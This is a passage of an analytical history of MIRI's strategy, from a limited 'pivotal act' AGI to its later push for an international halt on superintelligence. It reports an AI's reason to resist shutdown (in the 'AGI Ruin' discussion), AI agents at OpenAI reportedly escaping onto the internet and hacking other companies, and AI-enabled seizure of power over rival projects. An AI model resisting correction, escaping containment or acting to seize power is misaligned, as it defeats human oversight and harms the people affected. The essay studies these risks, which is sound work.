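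Wei Dai saw the disagreement similarly. In his view, Christiano was trying to match unaligned AIs, while MIRI was trying to beat them to stop them from improving themselves without limit. He thought both goals would be harder than their supporters believed. But he allowed that some people at MIRI, such as Soares, might be aiming to beat unaligned AIs because they expected disaster if aligned AIs only matched them, rather than because they were optimistic about winning.

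### When the lead is short

If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff takes two weeks, it will be far more powerful than everyone else, but only for about six months. Then a rival will build its own AGI, which will become superintelligent two weeks later without any of a minimal AGI's restrictions. A sovereign could use those six months to keep improving itself, but a minimal AGI is designed not to, so it has to finish its pivotal act before the rival AGI arrives.

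The condition is roughly

s + w/e ≤ L

where L is the lead, s is the time spent making the AGI safe, w is the time an unrestricted AGI would need for the pivotal act, and e is the fraction of full speed that the restrictions allow. Say that an unrestricted AGI needs 6 days, or 0.2 months, and the restrictions cut its speed to a tenth. The act then takes 0.2/0.1 = 2 months. A lead of 24 months leaves 22 for safety work and a lead of 6 months leaves 4, but a lead of one month is too short even if the project does no safety work at all.

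A project with a short lead can save time by doing less safety work or loosening the restrictions, but the safety work and restrictions are what made the limited AGI attractive. This is why the last two steps of MIRI's chain matter so much. If an approach to AGI needs years of extra alignment work, hardly any lead would be long enough.

Dai's comments in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* suggest that safety work may need a very long time. Cryptographers have published security proofs for algorithms that turned out years later to be insecure because the proofs rested on wrong assumptions, even though the whole research community was free to look for mistakes. Dai considers cryptography much simpler and better understood than alignment. A small team that values speed and secrecy can't get that much outside checking. Secrecy may lengthen its lead, but it also excludes many people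 who might have noticed a fatal error.

A long lead might also let the developers avoid using force. The pivotal act that Bensinger usually thinks of is the uploading plan, in which the uploaded researchers go on to build a CEV sovereign. If the developers are far enough ahead and work quickly enough, the sovereign could persuade the world to step back voluntarily. Bensinger called this a big ask, though probably not as big as CEV itself. With a short lead, somebody may have to stop others from destroying the world before the researchers finish.

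The chance of a long lead depends partly on whether a project can discover an important idea that its rivals miss. Bensinger thought Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how common such secrets are. The argument for thinking they are rare is that useful technology usually takes a great deal of work, and that a bigger prize attracts more people to look for it.

MIRI's reading of AlphaGo makes this problem worse. If existing techniques can reach AGI with more computing power and relatively few new ideas, the leading project has fewer secrets to keep, and any rival with enough money can follow it. The evidence that AGI might come early was also evidence that the leader's advantage might not last. That evidence made a sovereign look less feasible, but it also weakened the case for a slow, restricted AGI.

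### The idea came before the new estimates

Yudkowsky outlined a weaker AI with humans in the loop in October 2013, and his Arbital page on genies probably dates from June 2015. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. MIRI's staff revised their estimates in the year or two before April 2017. None of these later events can have given him the idea.

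His reason in 2013 was also different. He worried that a project might not trust itself to get CEV right on the first try, which is a concern about difficulty and would apply even to a project with no rivals.

A weaker form of the explanation still holds, because deep learning was already advancing quickly before AlphaGo. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the participant who remembered thinking about a minimal AGI in 2015 said he did so because AI research was already accelerating and nobody could stop it. This is one person's memory, and he now thinks the reasoning had important flaws. But it shows that time pressure could lead someone who followed MIRI's work closely to consider a limited AGI before the 2017 estimates.

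Bensinger doesn't date the effect of deep learning exactly, but he describes it after the events of 2014 and suggests that it gradually influenced MIRI's use of the word "alignment", which had changed by July 2016. This fits MIRI's statement that it was already moving toward research on machine learning when it revised its estimates. Most likely, Yudkowsky first thought of a limited AI as a fallback because a sovereign would be harder to build, and the fallback became the main plan as MIRI grew less confident that anyone would have time to build one.

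The fear of being overtaken was much older, since Hibbard and Legg had both raised it by 2008. Rivals became richer and more open about their aims, but MIRI had spent years planning for a sovereign while knowing it might have competition.

### What rivals explain and what they don't

Competition alone also wouldn't be a reason for the change, because a working CEV sovereign would stop others from building a dangerous AGI at least as well as a limited AGI would, and it wouldn't need a second AI afterward.

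The existence of rivals does explain why the first AGI must be powerful. A machine that only proves theorems would be much safer, but it couldn't stop anyone. Taylor recalled discussing weaker technologies at MIRI, including "weak nanotech", as possible routes to a pivotal act. Her colleagues found these unconvincing and thought they needed an aligned task-directed AGI.

MIRI wanted the AGI to be *no more powerful than that* because it expected each extra capability to make alignment harder. In a discussion of Tyre's four phases, someone suggested that the plan for 2016 to 2021 still amounted to getting a godlike AI and using it to take over the world. The reply was that MIRI had wanted "The minimal amount of power to do a thing which is otherwise impossible", and had explicitly tried to avoid godlike power.

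We can put the two limits together. Let c be how capable the AGI is, c_min the least capability that would stop the rivals, and c_max the greatest capability that the project can align in the time it has. The project needs

c_min ≤ c ≤ c_max

The case for a limited AGI requires that the project has rivals, that alignment is hard and that time is short. Without rivals, c_min would be zero and nobody would have to build an AGI yet. If alignment were easy at every level of capability, c_max would be very high and the project could build a sovereign even in a hurry. If alignment were hard but the project had centuries to work on it, c_max might eventually rise high enough for a sovereign too.

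A change in timelines could have mattered because less time lowers c_max. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, so it is the first thing to become impossible, while a minimal AGI may still be possible. This is the best version of the third explanation, and it works only because alignment is hard enough for the lost years to matter.

More rivals, on the other hand, probably raise c_min. Stopping two laboratories takes less capability than stopping hundreds of groups in many countries, particularly if those groups can all buy new chips after someone destroys the old ones. Competition therefore makes the limited AGI more urgent but also harder to build. If c_min rises above c_max, any AGI that the project could align in time would be too weak to stop its rivals.

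## What the change asks of the people in charge

An AGI powerful enough to stop every rival project could also do many other things for the people who give it orders. Arbital lists the temptation to misuse this power, which it calls *moral hazard*, as the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AGI. The makers of a sovereign face this temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over other people, while the operators of a task-directed AGI face it for as long as they use the machine.

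A programmer who wants a CEV AI to favor her own family has to change its goal before launch, while her colleagues are checking the code, because it won't take orders from her afterward. The operator of a task-directed AGI can still give it orders after launch, so he can misuse it without having planned to. He might carry out the pivotal act with the best intentions and decide two years later to use the AGI to win an election.

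The length of time matters even if the operators are unusually decent. Say, with invented numbers, that a sovereign's makers have a 5 percent chance of corrupting it for their own benefit, while the operators of a task-directed AGI have only a 2 percent chance each year of giving a disastrous order. Over 20 years, the operators' risk comes to

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

Builders can't easily remove this temptation, because it comes from the same feature that makes the AGI correctable. People who can stop the AGI, change it and give it new orders can also redirect it for their own purposes. If the builders made it refuse certain orders, it would refuse them even when the operators had a good reason to give them. It would also be part of the way to being a sovereign, because it would follow its builders' judgment over its operators' orders.

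### Decisions that pass to humans

Under CEV, the AI was supposed to work out which emergencies to treat and how, but with a task-directed AGI, people have to choose the pivotal act. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky told Christiano that long-range forecasting is "up to the humans". Christiano thought this had to mean humans working together with other genies. The genies' help would make the humans better forecasters, but they would then rely on more machines whose advice they had to check.

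Humans may need an AGI's help to choose the pivotal act. In a 2019 discussion of pivotal acts, one participant reasoned that the most realistic act is the one that requires the smallest lead over everyone else, and that finding it might take an AGI. If so, a project would have to build the AGI before it knew which act to use it for.

The essay *Winning Arms Races* rejects the idea of winning a race to AGI and then asking the AGIs for a way out. The AGIs may offer only plans that the winners have already refused to carry out. The essay's example is the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow before noon that day. This could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but the United States was never going to do it. A project that expects to perform a pivotal act should therefore ask beforehand which acts its members would go through with.

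The operators also have to judge what the act will do. Yudkowsky's Last Judge could only accept or reject a predicted outcome, but the operators of a task-directed AGI review many plans and can ask for changes to each one. This gives them more chances to catch an error and far more influence over what happens.

Finally, the people in charge have to give up their power when the danger is over. The CEV programmers would have done so by starting the AI, but a task-directed AGI remains available for further orders. Oliver Habryka expected Yudkowsky to handle this with very clear public commitments about what the AI would be used for, which would rule out letting its builders take over the world. Such commitments would help other people notice a betrayal, but it is much less clear who could enforce them against the owners of the most powerful machine in existence.

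### Dai's comparison of "success stories"

In 2019 Wei Dai compared five ways AI safety research might lead to a good future. He called them "success stories", because researchers who all said they wanted safe AI often had different endings in mind. Two of the stories correspond to MIRI's earlier and later goals. The *sovereign singleton* is a Friendly AI that takes over the world and optimizes it for human values. The *pivotal tool* is an oracle or task-directed AGI that performs one limited but decisive act and then waits.

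The other three need less of a lead. A *corrigible contender* follows its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AIs on equal terms, much as Christiano hoped. An *interim quality-of-life improver* is a fairly safe, limited AI that does things such as curing diseases while governments hold back anything more dangerous. A *research assistant* helps a leading project extend its lead until the project can attempt one of the other stories.

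| Story | Autonomy | Difficulty of the safety work | Reliance on human safety | Lead needed over competing AIs | Can it afford to lose capability for safety? | Does it need strong global coordination? | Is access controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrigible contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
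| Interim improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |

On Dai's scoring, the sovereign singleton and the pivotal tool differ only in autonomy, difficulty and reliance on human safety. So MIRI's change of goal made the AI less autonomous and the safety work easier, but it made the outcome depend much more on people.

The term "human safety", which puzzled some readers, refers to whether people can be trusted to handle the situations AI puts them in, even when the AI does what they ask. Dai had suggested elsewhere that AIs might, for example, give people power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them pleasures much more addictive than social media. An AI that was sincerely trying to help might also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument.

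David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed the score for the pivotal tool. He thought its reliance on human safety was low, because he imagined highly competent and careful people using it for an act that would prevent human safety problems. The reply was that Krueger had changed the question, since careful operators make a human failure less likely but don't reduce how much the outcome depends on them.

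The distinction is easier to see with two numbers. Let h be the chance that the people in charge fail badly, and r the chance that such a failure ruins the outcome. The risk is then

h × r

Suppose r is 10 percent for a sovereign and 80 percent for a pivotal tool. If h is 30 percent in both cases, the risk is 3 percent for the sovereign and 24 percent for the tool. Krueger's careful operators might reduce h to 5 percent, and the tool's risk to 4 percent. He could be right that a pivotal tool is reasonably safe with such operators, but r is still 80 percent, and the project has to be right about how good its people are.

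Krueger then suggested a possible pivotal command, in which the operator asks for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future while disrupting the existing world order as little as possible, and tells the AI to interpret all of this as intended.

This command is much more open-ended than an order to paint a car. It would grant a lasting power, so somebody would have to keep deciding for years which projects are unsafe. The phrase "as I intend" also makes the operator's intentions the standard for the rest of the command. If those intentions are confused or selfish, an AI that understands them perfectly will carry out a confused or selfish order. An order with a definite endpoint, such as producing a device for uploading researchers, would avoid part of this problem, but someone would still have to decide whom to upload.

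### The charge that it is a coup

One commenter told Rob Bensinger that an AI built to end the acute risk period would be a superintelligent weapon system, because it would use physical force to impose its operators' will on others. The commenter did not want to reach a good future through a global "AI-assisted coup", and thought people should first try hard to reach an agreement, backed by some way of discouraging brinkmanship, and consider less consensual options only if that failed.

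Bensinger answered that his usual example doesn't involve physically interfering with anyone. In it, uploaded researchers build a CEV sovereign that ends the danger to the world by persuading people. He specified that the persuasion must not amount to mind control, deceive people or otherwise violate their consent. If somebody tried to destroy the world before the persuasion worked, the uploads or the sovereign would have to stop them.

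Bensinger also questioned the commenter's fallback. He asked how anyone would know that the attempt at agreement had failed, since by the time people were sure, it would probably be too late to begin developing an aligned AGI. When he wrote this, he no longer thought pivotal acts were the best path, but the problem affects anyone who wants to keep one as a fallback.

His plan is easier to defend against the charge of force than against the charge of acting without consent. Nobody outside the project would have agreed to let it run researchers at thousands of times normal speed or start a sovereign. The sovereign's arguments would also be superhumanly good, and ordinary people would struggle to tell whether one had informed or overpowered them.

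A sovereign built directly under the first goal would face the same charge. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky objected to describing a Friendly AI as "a God to rule over us all". He imagined an AI that sets better background rules, and he thought the description was unfair to that future unless we also describe aging and death as a malevolent god that rules us now. His reply has some force against the word "rule", but a small group of people would choose to start the AI, while nobody chose aging and death for us.

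Defenders of CEV can say that its builders grab less power by handing their advantage to a process meant to serve everybody than they would by keeping it. One commenter who made this argument also recognized that people who don't trust the process might find it about as reassuring as hearing communists say they don't care who builds the AI, as long as it follows Marxist doctrine.

So the lack of consent is an objection to both goals, and the operators' continuing control is an objection mainly to the task-directed AGI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Jessica Taylor read Arbital's passage on moral hazard as acknowledging "massive power concentration". Habryka, who disputed claims that MIRI had planned to take over the world itself, agreed that its researchers had discussed very powerful AIs. They had also considered whether concentrating power might be good because it would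 reduce racing.

### Making the race worse

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued in 2022 that merely intending a pivotal act makes a project more dangerous, and that the harm can begin years before the project has an AGI. If a laboratory plans to shut down everyone else's AI by force, other institutions have good reason to distrust it, and its own staff may have trouble trusting colleagues who are comfortable with the plan. Critch preferred that people outside the project, including governments, help control dangerous AI.

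Suppose laboratory A announces that its first AGI will disable every competing system, and laboratory B believes it. B might have been willing to slow down for safety, but now it expects to lose everything if A finishes first. B will probably hurry, and hide its progress so that A can't tell how far behind B is. A then has to assume that B is close behind and spend less time on safety too.

Secrecy would not solve this, because a project can't recruit public support for a plan that it hides. But the threat has to be credible. Dai claimed that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI had inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued the other side, though he described his position as about 75 percent honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocate. He doubted that DeepMind's founders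 had expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to beat it. He thought they had more likely expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI at all.

Byrnes thought Dai had confused MIRI's attempt to build an AI with its efforts to tell people how important AI would be. The talks and introductions may well have sped up the race, but MIRI could have done both without trying to build anything. This answers the claim about DeepMind well, but it is a weaker answer to Critch, whose argument becomes stronger as the project gets closer to being able to carry out the act it intends.

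A project building a sovereign could provoke its rivals too, since a successful sovereign would also stop them. But the project can promise rivals that their wishes will count as much as its own, while the operators of a task-directed AGI can promise only to behave well and then give everyone a say in what comes next.

### No good task

Dai's objection that a race would restart after an AI burned all the GPUs applies only to a task-directed AGI, which stops once its job is done. A sovereign keeps acting, so it can deal with any new factory. But burning the GPUs was never Yudkowsky's real choice of task, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky was keeping the real task secret. Dai wasn't sure whether he was free to discuss it, but he thought it probably had similar problems.

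The secrecy may have been sensible, but outsiders can't check whether the real task is better than the public example. Uploading researchers may be a better candidate because it doesn't depend on chips staying destroyed, though it requires a lead long enough for the uploads to finish their work.

Byrnes thinks superintelligence requires good ideas and not much computing power. If he is right, the problem with GPUs is worse, because a few surviving computers might be enough for somebody to continue developing it. An AI would then have to control ideas as well as hardware to prevent this.

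Participants in the 2019 discussion had already disagreed about how safe the world would be after such an act. One thought that shutting down hostile AI would give researchers a much safer environment, even if they needed decades more to solve alignment. Another doubted that it would be much safer, because an extremely powerful AI would be taking human commands, many governments would want to seize it, and the act itself would have destabilized world politics. The first participant replied that an act which left the world in that state might not count as pivotal. That is correct by definition, but someone would still have to find an act that does count.

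### A small team checking its own work

Dai's most general argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* is that a small team can't be confident it has found all the *illegible* safety problems, even if alignment is in fact easy. These are problems that are hidden or hard to explain to the people making decisions. A careful team would therefore never launch its AI, which makes its plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

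This counts against both goals. Dai also argued that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics", relying on a new and controversial account of what makes things good. He considered this problem more serious for a sovereign, which has to act on that account. A team that only wants its AI to make two strawberries can leave more of the account unsettled.

The participant who had thought of the sovereign as a good test case defended building a task-directed AGI under strict conditions. He thought a team should try to solve alignment without being overconfident, and build nothing if it failed. If the team really had a solution, had checked it several times and had settled on a "sane and moral process" for governance, he would want it to go ahead, even with something like burning all the GPUs. He granted that concentrated power and the world's distrust were very serious concerns, but didn't think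 they were necessarily decisive.

Dai asked what that process could be, and whether anyone had written one down. He couldn't see how it would fit with speed and secrecy. He was also surprised, because the participant had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for nobody to build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The participant answered that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a team that knew how to make an aligned one might be right to build it first.

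They also disagreed about what to learn from cryptography. Dai had pointed to systems that were supposedly proven secure but later turned out not to be. The participant replied that this argument goes too far, because although many people overestimate the security of systems they design, an expert can still know that a system is secure in certain senses, under particular mathematical assumptions and against a particular class of attacks. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of world-class researchers had examined the AI over years or decades, under rules designed to counter their biases. He had once asked Yudkowsky how a team with only one philosopher would catch that philosopher's mistakes.

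Byrnes did not think a larger or more democratic project would avoid these dangers. An international AI laboratory modeled on the physics center CERN might follow a fairer procedure, but it would still have to rely on disputed philosophy and would overlook illegible problems. A few of its staff would probably also be able to seize enormous power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would build the AI first.

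He had understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad and every alternative was worse. Listing the plan's faults can't refute that case, so he asked Dai for an alternative, and said the request applied whether the plan was for a sovereign or a task-directed AGI. Dai proposed delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to raise many more geniuses, who could work on the problem as adults. Byrnes objected that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, so more of them would probably speed up both kinds of work and bring humanity to the same place sooner. The objection is strong against producing geniuses while the race continues, but weaker against Dai's full proposal, which includes the delay.

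Dai and the participant who defended task-directed AGI came to agree that anyone building an AGI should first meet an extremely high standard, and that nobody knows how to meet it. The participant guessed that they still disagreed about how high the standard should be for a desperate team. Dai would not endorse even the limited rule that a team may build AGI if someone else is about to. People tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless, so nearly every team in a race could decide that the rule applied to it.

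## How the second goal fared after 2017

MIRI's plan for a task-directed AGI required leading developers to choose an approach to AGI that people could understand well enough to align. By the time MIRI defended the plan to its donors in December 2017, its own researchers had started looking for such an approach.

### The private research program

Nate Soares described the researchers' work in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). Their most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to *gradient descent*, the method of small adjustments behind deep learning, that would work on a similarly wide range of problems but produce systems people could understand and direct. It didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares warned that it would not be able to sort pictures of cats any time soon. The researchers also wanted to make parts of the thinking process transparent, and to write software for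 testing deeper alignment problems than anyone had tested with software before.

In April 2017, MIRI said it should concentrate more on AGI that resembled existing machine learning. By late 2018, it thought that an AGI built on the principles of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust. Its plan therefore depended on a method that nobody had invented yet, while most of the field was improving the method MIRI wanted to replace.

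Soares called the immediate goal *deconfusion*, which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had wondered how 8 + ∞ could still equal ∞, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but later mathematicians developed better concepts that any student can now learn. Soares thought that people who talked about "aiming" a powerful AI, himself included, still lacked the concepts they needed.

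Some of the researchers hoped this work would eventually let them work on every basic problem of alignment. A footnote explains that they meant the problems of aligning an AGI for limited tasks, not everything that a "full CEV-class autonomous AGI" would require. MIRI was therefore working toward the second goal, even though the research did not resemble building a machine to carry out a specific task.

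MIRI kept the results private unless somebody decided to release them, partly because an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". It tracks errors without making any computer faster, so it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering programs that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance which branch a theory of alignment would resemble. He had also noticed that researchers avoided thinking about ideas that might be dangerous to share, and thought more freely in closed meetings.

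He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism. But he was optimistic about the research and wrote that none of the researchers expected it to die soon.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They thought it was moving too slowly for the time remaining. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or explored something new. MIRI remained just as pessimistic about most of the approaches other groups favored.

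A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the failure. MIRI (2025) wrote that its spending peaked in 2020 at $7.7 million, when its team was at its largest. Soares did not know whether the work failed because of how MIRI had done it, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If MIRI had done the work badly, another team might still succeed. If the subject was too difficult, perhaps no team could build a limited AGI. And if the theory was flawed, the failure would be weak evidence about approaches based on other theories. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because MIRI never published most of the technical details.

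### Two approaches that fail for different reasons

Yudkowsky was less uncertain. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and MIRI later republished it on its website with a new introduction. The list distinguishes two fundamentally different approaches to alignment, which roughly correspond to MIRI's two goals.

A CEV-style sovereign wants exactly what we would want, so it is safe even if nobody can stop it. A corrigible AGI somehow lets people stop it even though it doesn't want exactly what we want.

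Yudkowsky thought the sovereign would fail because human values are too complicated to put into an AI on the first try. Programmers can't write them out by hand, and he didn't think anyone had a dataset or learning method that could teach them. He thought the corrigible AGI would fail because almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to keep running. Training it to accept shutdown would be like training a system that understands arithmetic to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The rest of arithmetic contradicts this. For instance, 222 + 223 = 445, so 222 + 222 must be one less. The system might give the desired answer throughout training and then return to ordinary arithmetic when it meets a new kind of problem.

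People who mix up the two approaches can easily persuade themselves that alignment isn't so hard. If a critic says that an AI's values will contain mistakes, its designer can answer that people can correct them. If the critic then asks why the AI would allow this, the designer can answer that it will share our values. Each answer is a reasonable hope for one of the approaches, but together they assume that the AI is corrigible when its values are wrong and has the right values when it isn't corrigible. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the difference by asking whether a sovereign would let you destroy it. It would only if the best version of you really wanted that, in which case it would already have destroyed itself.

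Paul Christiano's proposal is harder to dismiss as a confusion of the two approaches, because it deliberately combines them in an AI that understands people just well enough to want their corrections. Yudkowsky's arithmetic example is a reason to doubt that such an AI would stay willing to be corrected in unfamiliar situations, but it is an analogy and doesn't prove that the combination is impossible.

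He also argued that developers could not escape these problems by making the AGI weak. Nobody had found a task that a safely weak AI could do and that would stop other projects, and he didn't expect one to exist. If one did, people could probably already do it themselves. He called burning all the world's GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power needed. Restricting what the AGI can do might not work either, because the ability to do one task carries over to similar tasks, as any method for driving red cars can also drive blue ones.

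Letting the operators reject a bad plan would help less than the pink car example suggests. An AGI is useful for a pivotal act because it knows things that its operators don't. A person in the thirteenth century could study an accurate drawing of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out. Operators who approve a plan for nanotechnology may be in the same position, and Yudkowsky doubted that any plan could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check.

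In effect, Yudkowsky concluded that even the least capable AGI that could perform a pivotal act would be too capable for anyone to align in time. He reached this conclusion even though he would have accepted an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

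Yudkowsky still considered the corrigible approach a little more workable than CEV, but he described it as unworkable, "less so than CEV, but still lethally unworkable". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a safe sovereign in time and a 1 in 50 chance of building a safe limited AGI. The limited AGI is 20 times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail 98 percent of the time. The failure is therefore compatible with the second explanation of MIRI's change of goal, because MIRI could have been right that the second goal was easier even if it was wrong to hope that the goal was easy enough.

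But nobody has tested the comparison by building either machine, and the evidence that the second goal was too hard comes largely from people who tried and lost hope. A commenter under MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought this evidence was weak because, by his estimate, only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the problem, many with similar basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they shared the wrong assumptions about space and time, and then Einstein solved the problem rather suddenly. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks alignment is hopeless, but it would be risky to build an AGI expecting a similar breakthrough before it is finished.

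### MIRI's advice in 2022

MIRI's staff did not completely abandon the idea of a pivotal act after Yudkowsky published his list. In 2022 one of them advised leading AI groups to aim for the easiest act to align among those that would end the acute risk period. This was the minimality principle that Yudkowsky had set out in 2017.

MIRI no longer had a plan of its own for solving alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky were explaining their views to other researchers and watching for promising ideas. The institute tried to make sure that any idea with even a slight hope of working received funding. It was prepared to devote all its resources to an idea with significant hope, but it knew of none.

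Someone can give this advice and still think every existing approach will probably fail, because a company that insists on building AGI can choose a more or less dangerous use for it. One reader objected that carrying out a pivotal act takes extremely good judgment, and that the people pushing AI forward had shown bad judgment by doing so. In this reader's view, the advice was therefore going to the people least likely to use it well.

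### From alignment research to policy

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, explained the decision in the 2024 update.

According to Bourgon, MIRI had until recently put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop dangerous projects than in an international agreement, because an agreement would so obviously be hard to enforce. It changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public was taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected.

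The first change was partly a response to OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. In a poll that fall, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take for AGI to arrive. The median was nine years and the average was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher's answer of 52. The second change followed an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, which the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

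Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote. She supported some policy work in the short term, but thought MIRI was better at research and could have more influence by giving governments and AI companies stronger technical arguments.

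In a briefing that September, MIRI (2024) wrote that human survival probably depended on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary. *The Problem* (2024), a longer statement of MIRI's position, warns that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe.

### The book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to MIRI, journalists were often split between calling it a must-read and dismissing it.

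MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book, and its Technical Governance Team released a more developed version that November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances until AI development can continue without risks such as human extinction. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research.

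It needs both parts because better algorithms get more out of the same computers. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after ten years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much computing power at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, slow research into better algorithms, or do both.

MIRI's position changed little in its 2026 statements. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounted how AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet that spring and begun hacking other companies in July. The incidents are good evidence that companies struggle to contain the agents they already have, but don't settle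 whether anyone could make an AGI corrigible.

In a memo it updated in October, MIRI also collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent people to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI. In November it began an advertising campaign against superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but complained that the campaign's video neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would threaten anyone. That is a serious weakness in an advertisement meant to persuade newcomers.

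Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares wants to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems while research continues on narrow uses such as cancer treatment and safer self-driving cars. This proposal resembles the "interim quality-of-life improver" in Wei Dai's comparison.

### A halt followed by human enhancement

In footnotes to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky recommend using the time gained by a halt to make people smarter, for example by uploading their minds, and leaving alignment to these smarter people. They don't think humanity should attempt alignment at its present level of ability. Soares also thought that regulators would struggle to recognize when it was safe to resume work on AI, whereas human enhancement was much less risky and its success was easier to judge.

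Not everyone at MIRI shares this view to the same degree. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a treaty as a way to gain time for developing safe AI practices. Both versions of the view keep the order of the 2017 plan, in which humanity removes the immediate danger first and makes its permanent choices later. MIRI hasn't given up on superintelligence altogether, and wrote in its 2024 update that never building one would be an enormous tragedy.

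| | Task-directed AGI | Halt and enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| What stops other projects? | An AGI performs a pivotal act | Governments enforce an agreement |
| What must people achieve first? | Align a powerful machine on the first try | Persuade the major powers to stop and let others check that they have |
| Where do smarter researchers come from? | Perhaps from uploads made with the AGI's help | From uploading or other methods developed without AGI |
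| What happens in the long run? | Humans deliberate and may build a sovereign | Smarter humans work on alignment and may build a superintelligence |

Uploading appears in both plans, but an AGI might invent the technology within months, while human scientists could take decades. The agreement has to last that long. Suppose it has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year. Its chances of surviving are then

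20 years: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54 percent

40 years: 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30 percent

The new plan does not require aligning an AGI at the start, but it leaves humanity dependent on politics for much longer. However, governments can notice and repair a weakness in a treaty, while the builders of a misaligned AGI might not get a second attempt.

The institute's earlier objection to a treaty, that every country and company would have a reason to cheat, still applies. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that if the powerful AI developers all held back, they would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. By the following spring, he was asking governments for something close to such a halt.

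The reason to cheat does become weaker if governments believe the danger is real. Suppose a government values the advantage of having the first superintelligence at 1, counts everyone's death as a loss of 20, and believes that building the machine has a probability d of killing everyone. It expects to gain by cheating only if

(1 − d) × 1 > d × 20

which means that d must be below 1/21, or about 5 percent. A government that believed MIRI would have no reason to cheat, and this helps explain why an institute that once left outreach to others now spends so much of its time on it. But the calculation assumes that nobody else will build the machine. A government that expects a rival to build it anyway may decide that it has little to lose by going first, so the agreement also needs inspections good enough to convince each side that the others have stopped. Scher acknowledged that inspectors would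 find it hard to distinguish dangerous AI work from harmless work.
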